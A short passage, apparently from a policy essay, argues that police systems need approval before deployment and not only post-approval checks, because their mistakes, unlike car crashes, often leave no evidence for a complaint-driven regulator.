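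These objections are good reasons to keep checking products after approval, but weaker reasons to skip approval, particularly for police systems. America can rely on recalls for cars because crashes and traffic violations leave evidence. Mistakes by police systems often leave none, so a regulator that waits for complaints could wait for years.
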